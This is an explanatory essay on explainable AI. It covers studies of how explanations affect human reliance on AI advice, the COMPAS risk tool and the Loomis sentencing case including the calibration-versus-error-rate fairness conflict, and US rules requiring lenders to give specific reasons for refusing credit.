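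Other results were less encouraging. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at Oregon State University in which 124 people watched an AI agent play a simple strategy game. The agent controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that the agent focused on. A third saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both.

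Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and at the end wrote down how they thought the agent worked. Only the group given both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group given none. In all four groups, most people might predict one decision correctly and miss the next, and there was no sign that anyone improved with practice. Even with the best explanations in this experiment, people could not reliably predict what the agent would do, which an operator needs to know before giving it another mission.

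The programme also failed to produce its computational model of explanation, which Gunning and colleagues call "a bridge too far". The psychologists did produce descriptive models that helped others design their studies, but without a model that predicts which explanations will work, researchers have to test each one on people. The managers also dropped their plan to test all the teams on one of two common problems, because they thought it more valuable to explore many kinds of problem. This made the teams' methods harder to compare. The managers concluded that no single solution suits every user.

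### Trusting a system at the right times

Appropriate trust is relying on a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people trust a system more in general may not help with this. The accuracy of a person working with an AI system depends on two kinds of case:

joint accuracy = (share of cases where the AI is right × how often the person is then right) + (share of cases where the AI is wrong × how often the person is then right)

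Suppose an AI system is right in 84 percent of cases. An analyst accepts 95 percent of its correct advice and corrects half of its mistakes, so their joint accuracy is about 88 percent. Explanations then make her trust the system more, and she accepts 98 percent of its correct advice but corrects only 34 percent of its mistakes. Their joint accuracy is still about 88 percent.

Something like this happened in the experiments of Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They had noticed that in earlier studies that found benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than the people it helped. In one study, people alone identified fake hotel reviews with 51.1 percent accuracy, people helped by the AI and its explanations with 74.6 percent, and the AI alone with 87.0 percent. Bansal and colleagues wanted tasks in which a person and an AI could each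 correct the other's mistakes, so they chose cases on which the two were about equally accurate.

The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. On the reviews, the AI was right 84 percent of the time. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually highlighted words, chosen by LIME, that had led the AI to its answer. For the logic questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had adapted from a preparation book. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, and they could earn a bonus by scoring above 90 percent, which they could not do by copying the AI.

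On all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. On the beer reviews, unassisted people were right 82 percent of the time, people who saw the AI's confidence 89 percent, and people who also saw the highlighted words 88 percent. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

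The book reviews were an exception, because there people who saw explanations corrected more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most of these mistakes were obvious to people working alone, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less. This could partly explain why Turek and Bansal report different effects when the AI is wrong. An explanation may help people who can already recognize a bad answer and mislead those who can't.

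Bansal and colleagues also tried to reduce blind agreement by showing the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting a recommendation does little to help someone who cannot work out the right answer. On the logic questions, 63 percent of those who saw these adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 45 percent of those who saw only its confidence, though the two groups were almost equally accurate.

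### When people can see the whole model

LIME's highlighted words are a post-hoc explanation, so a supporter of interpretable models might blame the method. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested models simple enough to show in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model, a weighted sum of each apartment's features.

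In the first experiment, some participants saw a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's numbers, and the other half saw only its prediction. Both models predicted the same prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in how people behaved had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

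People who saw the numbers inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last apartment in the test was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. People who could see this number corrected the price less than people who saw only the prediction, although seeing it might be expected to help them notice the mistake. A second experiment with lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, gave the same result.

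For the third experiment, participants gave their own estimate before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight that each person gave to its advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Participants gave about the same weight to the two-feature model with visible numbers and the eight-feature black box. However, those who could see the model's numbers corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted the earlier participants from the apartment. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and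 this almost eliminated the harmful effect of seeing the model.

A warning that a case is unusual may therefore help DARPA's operator more than a full view of the model. The participants were members of the public with no special knowledge of property, and a professional valuer might have spotted the extra bathrooms without a note. But an analyst sorting through hundreds of recommendations could easily suffer the same overload.

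### Explanations with nothing in them

A classic social psychology experiment had suggested that people respond to the mere presence of a reason. A researcher asked people waiting at a library photocopier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason, 94 percent if she said she was in a rush, and 93 percent if she said she had "to make copies", which told them nothing.

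Eiband, Buschek and colleagues tried the same idea with a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They asked 30 people to choose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app calculated nutritional values and how certain it was. The other ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

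Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten people given real explanations did, as did four of the ten given empty ones. Two people without explanations said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. The groups were very small, everyone had a background in information technology, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the differences statistically. Their advice to compare a new explanation with an empty one as well as with none is still sound. None of DARPA's four conditions used an empty explanation, so a rise in trust could have come partly from the system offering any explanation at all.

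Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, found that most explanations increase users' satisfaction, regardless of quality or correctness. They complain that many researchers still do little more than survey users with and without a proposed explanation, which almost guarantees a favourable result.

### Newer evidence

Bansal's participants worked with a language model that is now very old, and today's systems can generate fluent arguments for their recommendations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations of varying persuasiveness that a large language model had written for an AI system's predictions. The explanations did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. People relied more on the predictions, but their reliance rose as much for wrong predictions as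 for correct ones, and in some cases more. Persuasive explanations also made decisions slower and their timing less predictable, which could matter to a military operator with little time.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants, found that people did better with an explainable system than with no AI, but that explanations added little to the benefit of the AI's predictions. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller than the reported average. An earlier version of the analysis, Haag's *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (2025), also concluded that explanations were "not the decisive driver" of the improvement.

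Two medical studies show how much results can vary among experts, who are closer to DARPA's intended users than the public is. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI system's predictions alone and then with explanations as well. Adding explanations raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognizing melanomas and harmless lesions, from 79.9 to 82.7 percent. Of the 76, 34 improved, 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a literature review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons that found less benefit. They read brain scans correctly 82.5 percent of the time on their own, 87.7 percent with AI predictions and 88.5 percent when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced the AI. The last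 increase was not statistically significant.

Some of the variation comes from the users. Cau and Spano (2025) compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who do not. When the AI was wrong and not very confident, explanations of single predictions made the people who enjoy effortful thinking more likely to follow it and the others less likely to. DARPA had told its teams that they need not adapt explanations to differences in users' expertise, but these results suggest that differences between users can determine whether an explanation helps or harms.

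The results may also be mixed because many explanations do not tell people anything new. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes measuring an explanation by how much information it adds about the right answer, beyond what the person already has. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations helped people detect deceptive hotel reviews. They helped much less when people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, because they contained little that people's own judgements did not already reflect. For example, people reading a beer review already know that "delicious" is a favourable word, so highlighting it does not help them decide whether the AI is right.

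### Learning when a system fails

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that explanations can bring users to the right level of trust. It cites research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and paid little attention to its content. In a study of brain imaging, detailed, fluent explanations from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when it was wrong. The paper proposes making users check the advice, for example by asking them "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" before they can accept it.

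Work within DARPA's own programme gives some support to this idea. After the tank experiment, Dodge and colleagues came to think that participants were struggling because they had to invent their own way of using the explanations. The researchers adapted a procedure from the US Army, which since the 1970s has held after-action reviews to discuss what a unit planned, what happened and why. In their version, participants watched an AI agent play a more complex strategy game, predicted what should happen in the next few rounds, watched those rounds and described what happened. Participants then studied an explanation of the agent's choices, wrote down why it had made them and suggested changes.

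The researchers gave two groups the same explanations and asked both to find faults in the agent's reasoning, but only one group followed the review procedure. That group reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group. It also found more of the ten known faults, and a larger share of the problems it reported were real. Since both groups had the explanations, the improvement came from how people used them. The researchers did not test the steps separately, but they believe that making a prediction first kept participants from passively going along with the agent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants likewise corrected the model better when they had made their own estimates before seeing it.

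These people were looking for faults, while Bansal's participants were trying to get through 50 reviews. A drone operator reviewing her last mission has time to look for faults, and may find explanations more useful then than during the next mission. She can also learn over months, whereas Bansal's review tasks took an average of 13 minutes. Research on such learning is still limited. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task, and most involved simple classification or prediction.

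An analyst or operator therefore needs an explanation that covers when the system tends to fail, how uncertain it is now, and whether the present case is unlike those it has handled well. DARPA asked for much of this in 2016, but a list of the words or pixels behind one prediction provides little of it. Her satisfaction is also a poor measure of success, because empty explanations can satisfy her too. Suppose a drone navigates well in clear weather and badly in fog. A useful explanation leads the operator to fly it on clear days and ground it on foggy ones, and researchers can test for this by recording which missions she gives it next.

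## COMPAS and the Loomis case: explanations and fairness in court

Many American courts use risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. One of the most widely used is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by the company Northpointe. Unlike DARPA's analysts and operators, criminal defendants cannot decide how far to rely on the system, because a judge reads its output and makes the decisions that affect them.

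COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American news organization ProPublica. Defendants answer some of them, and the other answers come from criminal records. None of the questions is about race. The software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10, which Northpointe labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). The company treats the formula as a trade secret.

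### The case of Eric Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them. The report for his sentencing hearing included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three scales: misconduct before trial, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

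The same report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

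Loomis asked for a new hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) addresses his three reasons: he could not check the accuracy of the scores because the method was secret, the scores described groups of people although he had a right to a sentence based on his own case, and they took his sex into account.

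On secrecy, the court replied that Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including a list of 21 questions and answers about his record. The list recorded 12 arrests and five or more returns to custody while on parole. He could correct any wrong answer and argue that other information showed the scores were inaccurate, but he could not see how much each answer counted. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

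The ruling left Loomis with only part of what lawyers and researchers call contestability, the ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it changed. He could have proved a mistake in the list, such as 12 recorded arrests when there had been two, but he had no way to find out whether the formula gave arrests too much weight for a man of his age.

The court accepted that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision can get a medium or high score for violence without ever having committed a violent offence. The justices still thought a judge could consider the score alongside other information. They also thought that taking sex into account made the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism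 Algorithm* gives this some support. In Broward County, Florida, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, 47.5 percent of women with a high rating reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men, so the same rating indicated a lower risk for women.

Loomis lost by seven votes to none, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports. The court ruled that judges may consider COMPAS scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also have to give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must now warn the judge that:

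- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data and cannot single out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and the tool needs constant monitoring as populations change.
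- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

These warnings are the same for every defendant. A judge who reads them may give all COMPAS scores less weight, but cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low. In apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a warning worked well because it pointed to one unusual apartment.

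The trial judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the court accepted this. The claim is plausible, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and machine*, reviewed studies of risk assessment in criminal courts and found that it had a modest or nonexistent effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. But an average over many judges does not establish what influenced this one, and Loomis could test neither the formula nor the judge's account of his own reasoning.

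Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the decision but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. They had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief, which Abrahamson considered a mistake. She wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered a score. Loomis appealed to the US Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

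### ProPublica's audit

The warning about minority offenders reflects a dispute that began seven weeks before the ruling, when ProPublica published its analysis. Its reporters had used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County. They matched the pretrial scores to criminal records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. In the table below, "higher risk" includes both medium and high scores, as in ProPublica's analysis.

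| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 805 as higher risk, a false positive rate of 45 percent. The rate for white defendants was 23 percent. COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving a low rating to 48 percent of those who reoffended, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants who reoffended.

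Northpointe replied that COMPAS was unbiased because its ratings were about equally reliable for both groups. A score is well calibrated if people with the same rating reoffend at the rate it implies, whichever group they belong to. The table largely supports the company's claim, since 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended. ProPublica answered that this measure suits Northpointe's customers, mainly judges, and that the score looks very different to defendants whom it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

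*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate in their data from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error distorts the figures on how reliable a rating is, which Northpointe's defence depends on, but has little effect on the false positive rates.

### Why both claims can be true

Imagine a score that is perfectly calibrated. In each of two groups, 60 percent of people with a higher-risk rating reoffend, and so do 30 percent of people with a low rating. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of all members who reoffend, which is 50 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. With 300 people in each group, the counts are:

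| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 120 | 60 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 80 | 40 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 30 | 60 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 70 | 140 |

The false positive rate is 80 out of 150 in group A, or 53 percent, and 40 out of 180 in group B, or 22 percent. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a higher-risk rating in group A as in group B, although people with the same rating reoffend at the same rate in both groups.

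The general reason is visible if the false positive rate is written as a product of three ratios:

false positive rate = (reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × (wrong higher-risk ratings ÷ correct higher-risk ratings) × (share of reoffenders rated higher risk)

For group A, this is 1 × 2/3 × 0.8, or 53 percent. The first ratio depends only on the base rate. The second is the same for any two groups in which a higher-risk rating is equally reliable. If the base rates of those groups differ, their false positive rates can match only if the third ratio offsets the difference, which means the score misses a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other. The only exception is a score that never wrongly rates anyone as higher risk. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, credit proofs of such conflicts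 to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues.

Northpointe could equalize the false positive rates by setting a higher threshold for Black defendants, but the same label would then mean different things depending on race. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more.

### What an auditor needs

This kind of unfairness is a pattern across many people. Suppose COMPAS gave a complete and faithful explanation of a score of 7, listing the points for each prior arrest, age and unemployment. A Black defendant and a white defendant with identical answers would receive identical explanations. Neither could learn from them that, among people who never reoffend, Black defendants are twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating.

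ProPublica discovered this without knowing the formula, using the scores of thousands of people, their race and what they did afterwards. Publishing the formula would have helped Loomis, but it would not have revealed the error rates. An auditor needs the outcomes to calculate those, and some will always be missing because people whom judges keep in jail cannot reoffend outside it.

An auditor also has to know where the data came from. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes several ways bias enters a model. In the 1980s, a British medical school trained a program on its past admission decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the people who made those decisions had. Bias can also come from how an organization collects data.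 If the police focus on a neighbourhood with many immigrants, they record more crime there, even if the actual crime rate is average. A model trained on those records then predicts more crime there.

This matters for COMPAS because ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests or charges. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behaviour, Black defendants will have more prior arrests when COMPAS scores them and more new arrests afterwards. The score would then seem well calibrated while overstating the chance that a Black defendant will commit a crime. The problem would lie in how the police created the records, so neither the formula nor the table of outcomes would reveal it.

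Scores can still differ by race when the questions leave race out, because other answers can act as proxies for it. Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job. An auditor can check how well the inputs, taken together, predict a defendant's race, then leave out the ones that predict it best and see how the scores and error rates change. ProPublica did not have the access to the model that this test requires, so it fitted its own logistic regression to the scores. After adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and sex, it found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score.

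Rudin objects that this regression is itself a post-hoc explanation, and may be an unfaithful one. COMPAS probably does not treat age as a simple linear factor, and ProPublica divided defendants into only three age bands. If Black defendants were younger than white defendants within each band, the regression could attribute an effect of age to race. In her view, COMPAS might not depend on race except through race's connection with age and criminal history. Her objection does not apply to the false positive rates, because ProPublica calculated those by counting.

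### Rudin's three rules

For Rudin, the dispute illustrates why courts should not use secret or overly complex models. Her alternative for Broward County is a list of rules that a computer learned from the same kind of data:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
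- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. Abrahamson cites a similar result from a 2014 study, in which a model with four variables (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. Matching COMPAS does not mean that these simple models are very good, because in ProPublica's data COMPAS ranked a pair of defendants correctly about 64 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

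With 12 arrests on his record, Loomis would probably have met the third rule, and the prediction would have been no more favourable to him. But he would have known why he got it. He could have disputed the number of offences, or asked why a 40-year-old with four old convictions should count the same as a 25-year-old with four recent ones. The judge would have known that the prediction ignored the circumstances of the present crime, and could have considered them separately without counting them twice. Rudin argues that when the model is secret, judges have to guess how to make such adjustments. She also points to typing errors in COMPAS questionnaires, which are harder to notice when nobody can recalculate the score.

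She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require an organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

One objection is that the rule list does not make the predictions fair. It relies on age and prior offences, and the conflict between fairness measures applies to any imperfect model, however simple. If the police arrest Black people more readily, the third rule carries that bias into the prediction. This is a good reason to audit even interpretable models, but it hardly favours COMPAS, because a court can at least see the three rules and discuss whether the number of prior offences is an acceptable basis for a prediction.

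Practitioners may also find the list too crude. COMPAS gives ten levels of risk and a separate assessment of needs, such as housing and addiction treatment, which probation officers use to plan supervision. A yes-or-no list cannot replace all of that, though an interpretable points system could provide more levels. Judges also may not notice the faults of a model they can see. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the numbers inside a simple model were worse at correcting its largest mistake.

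The commercial objection is harder to answer, because a company cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin accepts that profit is one reason black boxes remain in use. Defenders of secrecy also say that people would manipulate a public model. This concern is reasonable for some uses, such as detecting fraud, but a defendant cannot change his age or criminal record before sentencing.

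Loomis could not check his score because Northpointe claimed the formula as a trade secret. The argument that COMPAS was too complex to publish is especially weak. According to Northpointe's guide, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin quotes, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, with limited use of factors such as substance abuse. If Northpointe had released the formula, Loomis would not have needed LIME or SHAP to understand it.

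### Explanations that make a model look fair

A company that keeps its model secret can still offer post-hoc explanations of it. Popoola and Sheppard review research showing why an auditor should not accept these explanations as evidence of fairness. Some researchers have built discriminatory models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the discrimination. Others have built simple stand-in models that look fair even though the original is unfair, a practice known as "fairwashing".

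Many different simplified descriptions can fit a model's outputs about equally well. Some may mention race or an obvious stand-in for it, while others attribute the same decisions to income or employment. If the company under investigation chooses the description, it has an interest in choosing a harmless one. An honest company can also mislead an auditor by accident. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs cannot certify that its reasoning is fair, and that better engineering will not remove this limit. Determining whether the reasoning is fair requires assumptions about cause and effect that the outputs alone cannot supply.

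They also describe the opposite situation, in which the outcomes look fair but the reasoning does not. A bank approves two applicants who are identical except for the group they belong to. The model penalizes one more heavily for debt and counts the other's income more favorably. Fairness measures based only on approvals would miss this difference, although it could affect what each applicant does before applying again.

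To detect such cases, Popoola and Sheppard propose a definition of fair explanations:

P(explanation | relevant facts, group A) = P(explanation | relevant facts, group B)

People who are alike in everything relevant to the task should be equally likely to receive any given explanation, whatever their group. The paper derives five requirements from this. A system should reason in the same way about every group, and changing only a person's group should not change their explanation. Explanations should also follow similar patterns across groups, be equally useful for improving one's position, and be equally easy to understand. No existing measure covers the last requirement. The paper's proposed audit has six steps, beginning with automated measurements and ending with tests on people.

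Under this definition, much of the dispute is about what counts as "relevant". If prior arrests count, the effects of unequal policing will pass the test. A system that gave everyone the same false explanation would also satisfy the equation, so an auditor has to test for faithfulness as well. The proposal is most useful alongside error rates. It could reveal, for instance, that a court's explanations are clear to some groups of defendants and confusing to others.

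### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can also affect whether a person challenges a ruling. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

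Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers attribute the rise in trust to a feeling that the process was fair. Feeling respected was the most important part of that sense of fairness, accounting for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust.

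These explanations serve a court that wants people to accept its rulings and file fewer appeals. They also serve a litigant who rightly lost and might otherwise spend money on a hopeless appeal. But they could harm a litigant whose ruling is wrong by discouraging a justified appeal. The participants had no real cases, and without correct and incorrect rulings to compare, the study could not measure whether explanations discouraged only the hopeless appeals. None of the three groups received an empty explanation like those in the diet-app experiment, so some of the effect may have come from the court's courtesy in explaining anything at all.

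Respect has value of its own, and a court that explains nothing treats people badly even when it rules correctly. But an explanation that only describes the process may not give a litigant anything to challenge. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish explaining how a system produced an outcome from justifying that outcome. They argue that people affected by a decision want both, partly because these people see the system as expressing the values of the institution that uses it. Justifying Loomis's score would have required defending the use of arrest records and a national comparison group, and his lawyer could have attacked either. *Enabling contestation* (2026), a dissertation on AI in the courts, likewise treats explanation as a way for litigants to challenge evidence and legal arguments. European rights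 to contest automated decisions share this aim.

Researchers could test for this by giving people rulings with known errors and recording whether an explanation helps them find the error and appeal on that ground. A good explanation would increase appeals against wrong rulings and reduce appeals against correct ones. Evidence from real cases would be better, but the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the United Kingdom, found no study of how AI had affected a person whose case went through an AI-assisted process.

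## Refused credit: reasons, counterfactuals and what to do next

Eric Loomis never learned how much each answer counted towards his COMPAS scores. Americans who are refused a loan are in a stronger position, because federal law entitles them to specific reasons. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976.

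The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the detailed rules under the Act, reviewed the purposes of this duty in a circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). Courts have reasoned that lenders who know they must explain a refusal are less likely to discriminate. The Senate committee behind the 1976 amendments also wanted the reasons to help applicants improve their credit or correct false information. These aims can conflict, because a reason must be the true one to deter discrimination, but the true reason may be something the applicant cannot change.

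### What the notice has to contain

The CFPB's Regulation B implements the Act. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or explain how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach the passing score is not specific enough. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit.

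The agency's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to include it, even if the applicant cannot see how her car relates to repaying a loan. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the rule puts faithfulness ahead of plausibility.

The standard is otherwise modest. The CFPB does not require a specific number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help, which fits Miller's finding that people want a few selected causes. A lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without saying that she had not lived at her address for long enough.

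Some lenders combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A lender that refuses an applicant because of overdue debts must name those debts, not merely report that it consulted her credit file.

### How a lender derives the principal reasons

Suppose a bank uses this formula and approves every application that scores at least 8:

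score = 2 × income in units of 10,000 − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

An applicant earns 30,000, has missed one payment and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the bank refuses her. To find its reasons, it compares her points on each factor with those of a typical approved applicant:

| Factor | Applicant | Her points | Typical approved applicant | Points | Shortfall |
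|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 6 | 40,000 | 8 | 2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Years at address | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | | 5 | | 12 | 7 |

The missed payment produces the largest shortfall, so it is the principal reason. Income and length of residence tie for second. This is a contrastive explanation with the typical approved applicant as the foil, so the reasons depend on who that applicant is.

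According to the CFPB, a lender can compare an applicant's points with the average for people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, or with the average for all applicants. It may use another method only if the results are substantially similar. The typical approved applicant in the table scores well above 8, so a comparison with that applicant would have to meet this condition, and it might fail.

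Suppose the people who only just pass have an average income of 40,000, half a missed payment and two years at their address, which gives an average score of 8.5. The applicant scores 2 points less than they do on income, 1.5 less on missed payments and the same on residence. Income is now the principal reason, although neither the applicant nor the formula has changed.

The comparison with all applicants closely resembles SHAP. For a score that adds up points, a factor's SHAP contribution is the person's points on it minus the average, if the calculation treats the factors as independent. A neural network has no separate points for each factor, so a bank with one may use SHAP to produce them. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB warned that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable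 models. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is therefore also a legal problem for lenders.

### The rules on AI models in late 2026

The CFPB also stated in the circular that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons are inaccurate or too vague.

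The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (2025), an advocacy organization, pointed out that the withdrawals did not change the underlying statutes, regulations or official interpretations, so a bank that uses a neural network still has to give accurate reasons. The withdrawals did remove the agency's explicit statement that a bank may not use a model it cannot explain. A bank might now argue that its best available approximation is good enough, but that argument would be hard to defend because the commentary still requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered".

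In April 2026 the CFPB made larger changes to Regulation B, summarized on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*. It removed the "effects test" and declared that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is responsibility for a neutral rule that disproportionately harms a protected group. The changes took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The regulation still covers notices of refusal.

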